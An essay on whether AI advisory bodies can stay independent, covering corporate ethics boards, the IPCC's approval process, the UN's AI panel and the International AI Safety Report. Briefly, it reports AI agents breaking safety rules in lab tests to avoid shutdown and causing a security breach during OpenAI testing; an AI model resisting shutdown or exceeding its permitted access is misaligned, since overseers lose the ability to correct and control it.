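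A committee that reviews projects has no obvious occasion to review an officer's question to a general AI assistant, although it could review the rules for using one. In January 2026 the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted that a police intelligence report had included a football match that never took place, an error produced by Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. The force had used the report to support a ban on Israeli fans attending a game in Birmingham. Guildford, who had earlier told members of Parliament that nobody had used AI, retired the same month.

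Relins and Birks want police to prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is adequate evidence about them. They also call for a national body with the independence and authority to produce that evidence. Few of Britain's local forces could afford to test such models themselves, so there is a strong case for national testing. A complete pause is harder to defend, because a model that helps an officer reword a press release is much less dangerous than one that assesses a suspect. The government announced a national centre for AI in policing in January 2026, but part of the centre's job is to spread the technology.

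### Where the influence comes from

Publication helped in the West Midlands, at Axon and, through a leak, at OpenAI. It gives the advice to people with power the board lacks, such as customers, investors, judges and elected officials. Companies can fairly object that a board free to publish anything could reveal trade secrets, and that managers may then stop showing it unfinished plans. A workable compromise is to let members publish their conclusion and reasons after a fixed delay, and to let the company remove confidential technical details but not the conclusion.

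Giving advisers early access to plans also helps, but a chief executive can withhold it when it matters most. Altman announced plans for erotica in a post that surprised his own employees, and Smith announced the school drones nine days after a massacre. Both companies had an ordinary process for consulting advisers, but their chief executives bypassed it.

Resignation puts pressure on an organization when many respected members are ready to leave together over a decision the public can understand. Dignum and Floridi showed in the EU's expert group that threatening to resign can be enough. An adviser who only threatens to resign is also still there for the next dispute. Leaving quietly achieves little. If the two missing members of OpenAI's council left in protest, outsiders have learned nothing from it.

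Allies inside the organisation can keep raising an objection after the advisers' meetings end, and they know which plans the advisers haven't seen. In 2018 Google's employees forced the company to let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage expire, so managers took it seriously when employees petitioned in 2019 to remove Kay Coles James from the company's AI ethics council. But employees don't necessarily side with outside experts, and the pressure from this petition led Google to dissolve the council. Employees' power also varies, and in April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of workers who had protested against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

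These four sources of influence can partly substitute for one another. OpenAI's council had no right to publish, but someone who knew about its advice talked to a newspaper. Boards can't rely on leaks, though, and a company that suspects one will probably tell its advisers less next time.

### Joining or refusing

An expert invited to join such a board has to decide with very little of this information. The argument for accepting is that the company will build the product anyway, and somebody who understands the dangers should see it early. Bryson would have spent a day looking for faults in Google's policy on facial recognition. OpenAI's advisers changed the wording of messages that parents receive about a child in distress, and a better message might save a life. If careful experts refuse, the company can appoint less careful people.

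The argument for refusing a seat is that, as sceptics point out, an organisation gains from the appointment itself. Google published its board members' names and achievements weeks before their first meeting. Members who later disagreed with the organisation might find that they had helped with what critics call ethics washing, and that confidentiality prevented them from saying so. Serving on the board would also leave them less time for research or campaigning that might put more pressure on the organisation from outside.

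A board's value to the company depends on its members' standing, so if enough well-known experts refused to join, the board would be less useful for deflecting criticism. This weakens the argument that somebody worse will take the seat of an expert who refuses, although one expert refusing alone would not have this effect.

Accepting a seat on a company's advisory body makes sense when members can publish disagreements, see plans before the company announces them, and leave without losing the right to explain why. Experts can get such terms most easily before they accept, because that is when the company most wants their names. OpenAI's announcement offered none of these terms. Members of its advisory body could still help with features such as parental controls, but they were poorly placed to oppose a product.

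### Proposals for stronger boards

Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier turned these difficulties into a set of design choices in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). They wrote for companies that develop advanced AI, and asked how a board could reduce the risks from those companies' systems. Google's council and Axon's board were among the failures they had in mind. They set out five choices, with options for each, and did not claim that one design would suit every company:

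- **Responsibilities.** A board could advise the company's directors, oversee decisions to release models, support risk assessments, interpret the company's ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers.
- **Legal structure.** It could be part of the company or a separate organisation. Meta's Oversight Board, with its trust, is an example of the second kind.
- **Members.** The company has to settle who chooses them, how many there are, what expertise and backgrounds they need, and whether it pays them.
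- **Decisions.** The rules must say how members vote and whether the result binds the company.
- **Resources.** Members need time, money, staff and information, and perhaps their own outside experts.

The whistleblowing role is the most original of these, because it would give a board its own source of information. An employee worried about a secret project could tell the advisers directly, so they wouldn't have to wait for a manager to put the subject on the agenda. The board would also have an established way to gain allies inside the company, instead of relying on luck. Employees would need protection from retaliation, and the board would need staff who could tell a serious warning from a personal grievance.

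A separate legal structure protects a board's money and makes the board harder to close, but it may put members further from the engineers whose plans they need to see. An internal board may be closer to those engineers, but the company can more easily cut its funding or close it. A board's decisions are binding only if the company agrees to be bound, and the companies most willing to agree are probably those least likely to need stopping. A company can also change a rule it made for itself unless a contract, a trust or a law prevents that.

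If a company agreed to obey its board, the exact terms would matter as much as the agreement itself. Suppose Axon had promised in 2018 to obey its ethics board on any trial of a new weapon. The board's vote in May 2022 would have stopped the police trial, but Smith could still have announced the school drones in June, because an announcement isn't a trial. To prevent that, Axon would also have had to bar executives from announcing a product before the board had reviewed it.

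## Whether an international panel can be independent of both governments and industry

An international panel on AI has to satisfy nearly 200 governments, whereas OpenAI, Google and Axon each set up a board to advise one company. Many of the people who know the technology best work for the companies that sell it. The usual model for such a panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments a formal role in its work. The UN's panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, gives them almost no formal role.

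### How the climate panel works

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988, and nearly all governments have joined. It assesses published research and does none of its own.

Governments agree the outline of a report, which lets them decide which questions it covers. They and some outside organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments picks from the nominees. The authors are unpaid. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors answered more than 78,000 comments.

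Governments have the most power over the short summary for policymakers, which the authors also draft. Delegates spend about a week going through it line by line, and they decide by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence. Authors attend and can reject wording that their chapters don't support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole and do not edit them.

This process is slow. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. In 2024 and 2025, governments repeatedly failed to agree even on a timetable for the next set of reports.

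### What governments cut in Berlin

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on how to reduce emissions. The scientists' draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had grown. Much of the recent growth came from upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several developing countries feared that others would use the figures to argue about who should cut next. Delegates removed the figures from the summary, though the figures remained in the much longer technical summary and in the chapters.

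Delegates also removed most of the summary's text on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on that subject, publicly complained that many of the people editing the text were also their countries' climate negotiators. They had little reason to approve a sentence that might later weaken their position. He suggested that policymakers had in effect written the summary that was meant to inform them.

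The scientists' right to reject unsupported wording in the summary did not help Stavins, because it gives them no way to keep a true sentence in.

Some of the report's other authors thought the governments' objections to the figures had some merit. The figures sorted countries by present income, which was one choice among several. Sorting them by total emissions since 1850 would have made different countries look responsible. The objecting diplomats, who had an interest in the answer, were making Jasanoff's argument about where science ends and policy begins.

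### Whether approval commits governments

The main defence of line-by-line approval is that it commits governments to the findings. A delegate who has accepted every sentence of a summary can't easily dispute it later in the climate negotiations. If that is right, the cuts made in Berlin helped secure a valuable commitment from governments to the text that remained.

Governments approved the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, though the United States said its approval did not mean it endorsed the findings. At the UN climate talks in Poland two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion". In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

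The same report also had one of the clearest effects of any IPCC document. Within days of its release, British ministers asked the Climate Change Committee for advice on a net zero target, which became law the following June. But Britain already had a climate law with broad political support. Approving a report seems to constrain mainly governments that were already willing to act. Reluctant governments still resist, but they seem to do so more mildly, by disputing the wording, which is better than denying the physics.

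### How the UN set up its AI panel

The idea for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, convened in 2023. One of its two co-chairs was James Manyika, a senior Google executive. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the body's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Governments promised both in the Global Digital Compact, agreed the same month as the report, and created them on 26 August 2025. This was a notable success for an advisory-only body, though some governments probably wanted a panel anyway, since they had been negotiating the compact for months before the final report came out.

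The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when they think these are needed. Military uses of AI are outside their remit.

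More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Three UN organisations reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then sent the General Assembly a list of exactly 40 names.

The resolution had passed without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, as Newsday reported, and said her country would not cede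 authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

The complaint about the panel's authority is weak, because the panel has none. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because governments had to vote on the list of 40 members as a whole. Ukraine objected to only one member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank, but had to abstain on all 40 to register its objection. Tunisia also abstained.

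### What the resolution left undecided

Once appointed, the members can publish their findings without the government approval that the IPCC's summary requires. The FAQ states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Countries disagreed over this arrangement. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that his side wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

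Because they couldn't agree on detailed principles, governments adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution. The IPCC's rules come from its member governments. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out most of theirs, and the resolution gives them little to start from:

- It does not say what counts as agreement among the members, or what happens to a minority view.
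- It requires no outside review of drafts.
- Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but nobody has to publish the disclosures or act on them.
- No rule covers the removal of a member.

Britain voted for the list and urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they decided. In June, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, described its procedures to the General Assembly in some detail (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members chose among seven working groups, every draft and meeting was open to the whole panel, and a smaller group with volunteers from each working group made urgent editorial decisions. Bengio said the panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts.

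The resolution also lets governments decide in the General Assembly, during a review in 2027, whether the panel's terms of reference continue. Its members serve until February 2029, so a government that dislikes the panel's work won't have to wait for them to leave before trying to stop it.

### A report that recommends nothing

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half and released it on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. The report describes fast progress in AI and much slower progress in controlling it. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. There are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions, and some have broken safety rules in laboratory tests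 to avoid being shut down. Governments also face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, since by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

Reporters at the launch kept asking what governments should do. The night before, the US government had let Anthropic bring back two models it had forced the company to disable, and one reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to test models before release. Both co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their job, according to a United Nations transcript. Ressa said this made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

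Bengio defended the rule against prescribing policy by arguing that facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the facts. He cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries as an example. The example is odd, because the IPCC has the same rule. Its summaries became contested because governments approve them. The IPCC's troubles are therefore a good argument for keeping governments out of the text, but they are little evidence on whether scientists should make recommendations.

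A reporter from Agence France-Presse argued the opposite, saying that climate scientists had spent decades describing the problem and it hadn't worked. Bengio answered that many panel members give policy advice in their other roles, and that the UN had assigned the political work to the Geneva dialogue.

The panel may not prescribe policy, but that limit was hard to keep even on the day the report was introduced. Ressa told the same briefing that the report was "very firm" that governments should regulate the systems that persuade and manipulate people instead of policing individual posts, which is policy advice by any ordinary standard. Guterres, introducing the report, told governments not to wait, so the panel's findings were released alongside a prescription from someone else.

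The Geneva meeting could not adopt rules. Under the resolution, its formal product is a summary by its co-chairs, and governments are to seek "common understandings" only at the second dialogue, in New York in 2027. Developing countries had spoken warmly of the panel at the June briefing, where Uruguay's representative called it impartial. Academics and writers reacted more sharply to the report.

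Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's report defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who build them. He compared this with earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU and found that each successive definition gave less attention to developers. He also conceded that the report elsewhere attributes most harm to decisions about design and deployment. Scientists expect to settle definitions among themselves, but this one may affect whom a future law holds responsible.

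### The members who work for technology companies

Oweke found that nearly everyone in the negotiations wanted to protect the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from large technology companies. Four of its members nevertheless have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. The panel's *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce.

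Four out of 40 is a small share compared with the EU's expert group, where companies had close to half the seats, or President Trump's science council, where executives and investors had nearly all of them. A panel on AI would also probably struggle to do without people from industry. Ressa said at the launch that companies had produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. The IPCC has also had authors from oil companies, including a scientist at ExxonMobil, but they were a handful among hundreds, and their employers did not hold most of the evidence.

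How much four members can influence the text depends on how the panel settles disagreements, and it has not published that rule. If every member must consent, one member can hold out, as industry's members did over "red lines" in the EU group. The preliminary report rests on "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point, which suggests that a small minority could not have blocked much.

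A panel can get companies' knowledge in other ways. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested separate advisory councils for industry and civil society, and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group. Companies would have been consulted on new developments without voting on the findings.

The panel has already published one document that must have been unwelcome to a large AI company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on a security breach that AI agents caused that summer during testing at OpenAI. The members concluded that stopping the breach did not guarantee that people could control more capable systems. This is evidence of independence from industry, but it is weaker than it seems because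 none of the members works for OpenAI, and Google and Meta compete with it. A critical brief about Google DeepMind or Meta would be stronger evidence.

### Money and staff

The resolution asked the UN to support the panel "within existing resources" when the UN was short of money. When a reporter raised this in February, Guterres said he was sure the panel would get funding, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The funding came from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation funded from the fortune of eBay's founder.

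Voluntary funding puts the panel's members in an awkward position. In June Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel was independent of every government, and in the same speech asked those governments to keep paying for meetings like the one the panel had held in Madrid. If governments paid an annual contribution set by formula, the co-chairs would not have to ask, but the countries that owe the UN the most would then leave the panel short of money.

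The most careful case against these arrangements is *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), published a week after the report came out. The report names the donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and doesn't separate money from help in kind. It also contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues wrote that this was "not evidence of capture", but they objected that readers have to take the panel's independence on trust.

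The AI panel could draw on how other bodies handle experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish all declarations and to have a standing committee, with rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. Publication would cost very little. A public database might deter some industry experts, but they have already had to disclose the same facts to the UN.

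Their other worry is the secretariat. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it, and hoped to draw on staff from across the UN instead. That office now coordinates it anyway, with people from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The same three organisations reviewed the candidates. The office's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* says the office also advises the UN's leaders on AI and "advocates for digital cooperation", so it has policies of its own to promote.

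According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and gives substantive help only when the panel asks. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. But the panel's 40 members have other jobs, meet mostly online, and had a few weeks to write a long report, so they must have relied on someone else for help. Tucker and colleagues propose clearly separating the scientific work from the secretariat and replacing gifts from individual countries with a common fund.

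Dignum was a member of the UN body that proposed the panel, so she is a credible critic with some stake in how it turns out. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has itself received money from the Omidyar Network.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

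Ties of this kind are common in AI safety research, because a few wealthy donors have funded both the research and the companies. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, started in 2025 with money from donors who included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It isn't obvious which way this funding would bias anyone. Bengio is one of the best-known critics of how these companies build AI, and the same donors fund a good deal of research into catastrophic risk. A reader might reasonably worry more that the panel will give catastrophic risk too much space than that Bengio will go easy on the companies.

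### Which evidence and which risks

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report emphasizes the most advanced models and catastrophic risk and covers the everyday harms of existing systems in little depth, which matches the research interests of some prominent members.

The report only partly supports this criticism. Its main chapter on evidence has eight headings, of which three concern the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies or unequal access to it, and two concern human rights and the erosion of shared facts. The criticism fits the publicity better. The co-chairs stressed loss of control at the launch, and the panel's first brief was entirely about it. The dispute also predates the panel. Dignum was one of the two academics whose threat to resign reduced long-term risks to a footnote in the EU's 2019 guidelines. She and Bengio disagree about what matters most in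 AI. Better procedures would not change that, but a published method for ranking topics would let outsiders see whose view had prevailed and why.

The hardest problem for a panel's independence is where its evidence comes from. The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Yet Tucker and colleagues point out that its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, and that it doesn't explain how it corrects for this. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. The best-known estimates of this kind come from METR, a non-profit that tests models. METR is separate from the developers but still needs them to give it access to models before release.

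Climate scientists mostly avoid this difficulty because governments and universities, rather than oil companies, run the satellites, weather stations and ocean buoys. AI companies, however, can withhold almost everything about an unreleased model. The UN panel may only synthesise existing research and has no power to request documents, whereas the EU's scientific panel can at least ask the Commission to demand them. The UN panel would still depend on what the companies chose to release even if it published declarations from all 40 members, removed the four from industry and moved its secretariat to another continent.

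The panel can label the evidence. Each claim about a model could carry a note on who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether anyone outside the company had repeated it. The IPCC does something comparable for uncertainty, using "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66 per cent. Tucker and colleagues want similar language from the AI panel, along with an open account of where members disagree.

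Meeting that last request would show readers how far apart the panel's members are, which they can't find out now. Ressa said that when 40 scientists must agree they "build toward the center", so their concern is at least as great as the report suggests. If so, some members hold more alarming views than the text shows, and others presumably hold less alarming ones. The resolution's phrase about independence and rigour doesn't require the panel to publish either set of views. But the mandate, as the report describes it, includes documenting disagreements, and a minister deciding how much to spend on the risk would want to know about them.

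### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also leads a second international assessment, which handles government influence differently. The countries at Britain's 2023 AI summit commissioned it, and the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. It covers only general-purpose AI and the risks from the most advanced systems. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, but that panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the content. Like the UN panel, they recommend no policies.

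Companies have a similar role. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft, as did a larger number of civil society groups. These reviewers could point out mistakes but were not authors.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | A bureau that governments elect, from nominations | The secretary-general proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair |
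| Governments' control of the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary | None | Comments only |
| Full report | Every six to seven years | Every year | Roughly every year |
| Secretariat | At the World Meteorological Organization | Coordinated by a UN office that also works on AI policy | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an institute Bengio founded |

This gives the chair a great deal of power. Under the rules for the series set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the secretariat advises him on who should write the report and on making the text suitable for policymakers, but he chooses the writers. Nine of the secretariat's 14 members work at the AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and that government owns the copyright. The report therefore depends on a government that wants to attract investment in AI,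 though this dependence is less visible than edits by a government delegate would be.

The two efforts are also less separate than they look. Bengio and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, worked on the Safety Report, the latter two as senior advisers. The phrase "evidence dilemma" appears in both summaries. A minister should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation. The overlap has benefits, since Bengio's team had already done much of the reading when the UN gave him a few months to produce a report. It would worry people less if the UN panel's next chair had not worked on the Safety Report.

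The United States had an expert on the advisory panel for the first Safety Report but is not listed among those who nominated reviewers for the 2026 edition. The American government has now voted against the UN panel, dropped out of the Safety Report and ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC. The role these bodies give governments ranges from large to almost none, so it is difficult to argue that a different balance would have kept the United States in. Yet most of the computing power that concerns the UN panel is in the United States.

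### Whether any government has acted

Neither AI report makes recommendations that a government could follow or reject, so neither can have an agreement rate. Governments also have no duty to respond to them. At most, one can look for a decision in which officials say they relied on the findings.

California comes closest to a case of the International AI Safety Report influencing a law. In June 2025 a group of experts convened by the state's governor published a report on advanced AI that cited the first Safety Report. That September the state passed a law that adopted several of the group's ideas. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Two of the group's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, went on to help write the Safety Report's 2026 edition. The Safety Report's influence probably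 came through people like them at least as much as through the document itself, and California might well have passed the same law without it.

It is harder to name a decision that came from the UN report, which was only five months old in December 2026. Its most likely readers are governments without their own experts. The report may help their ministers negotiate with better information, a benefit that would not show up in legislation. The panel's first full report is due for the New York dialogue in May 2027. The General Assembly will review the panel later that year, so the members will deliver their findings to the governments that are about to decide whether the panel continues.
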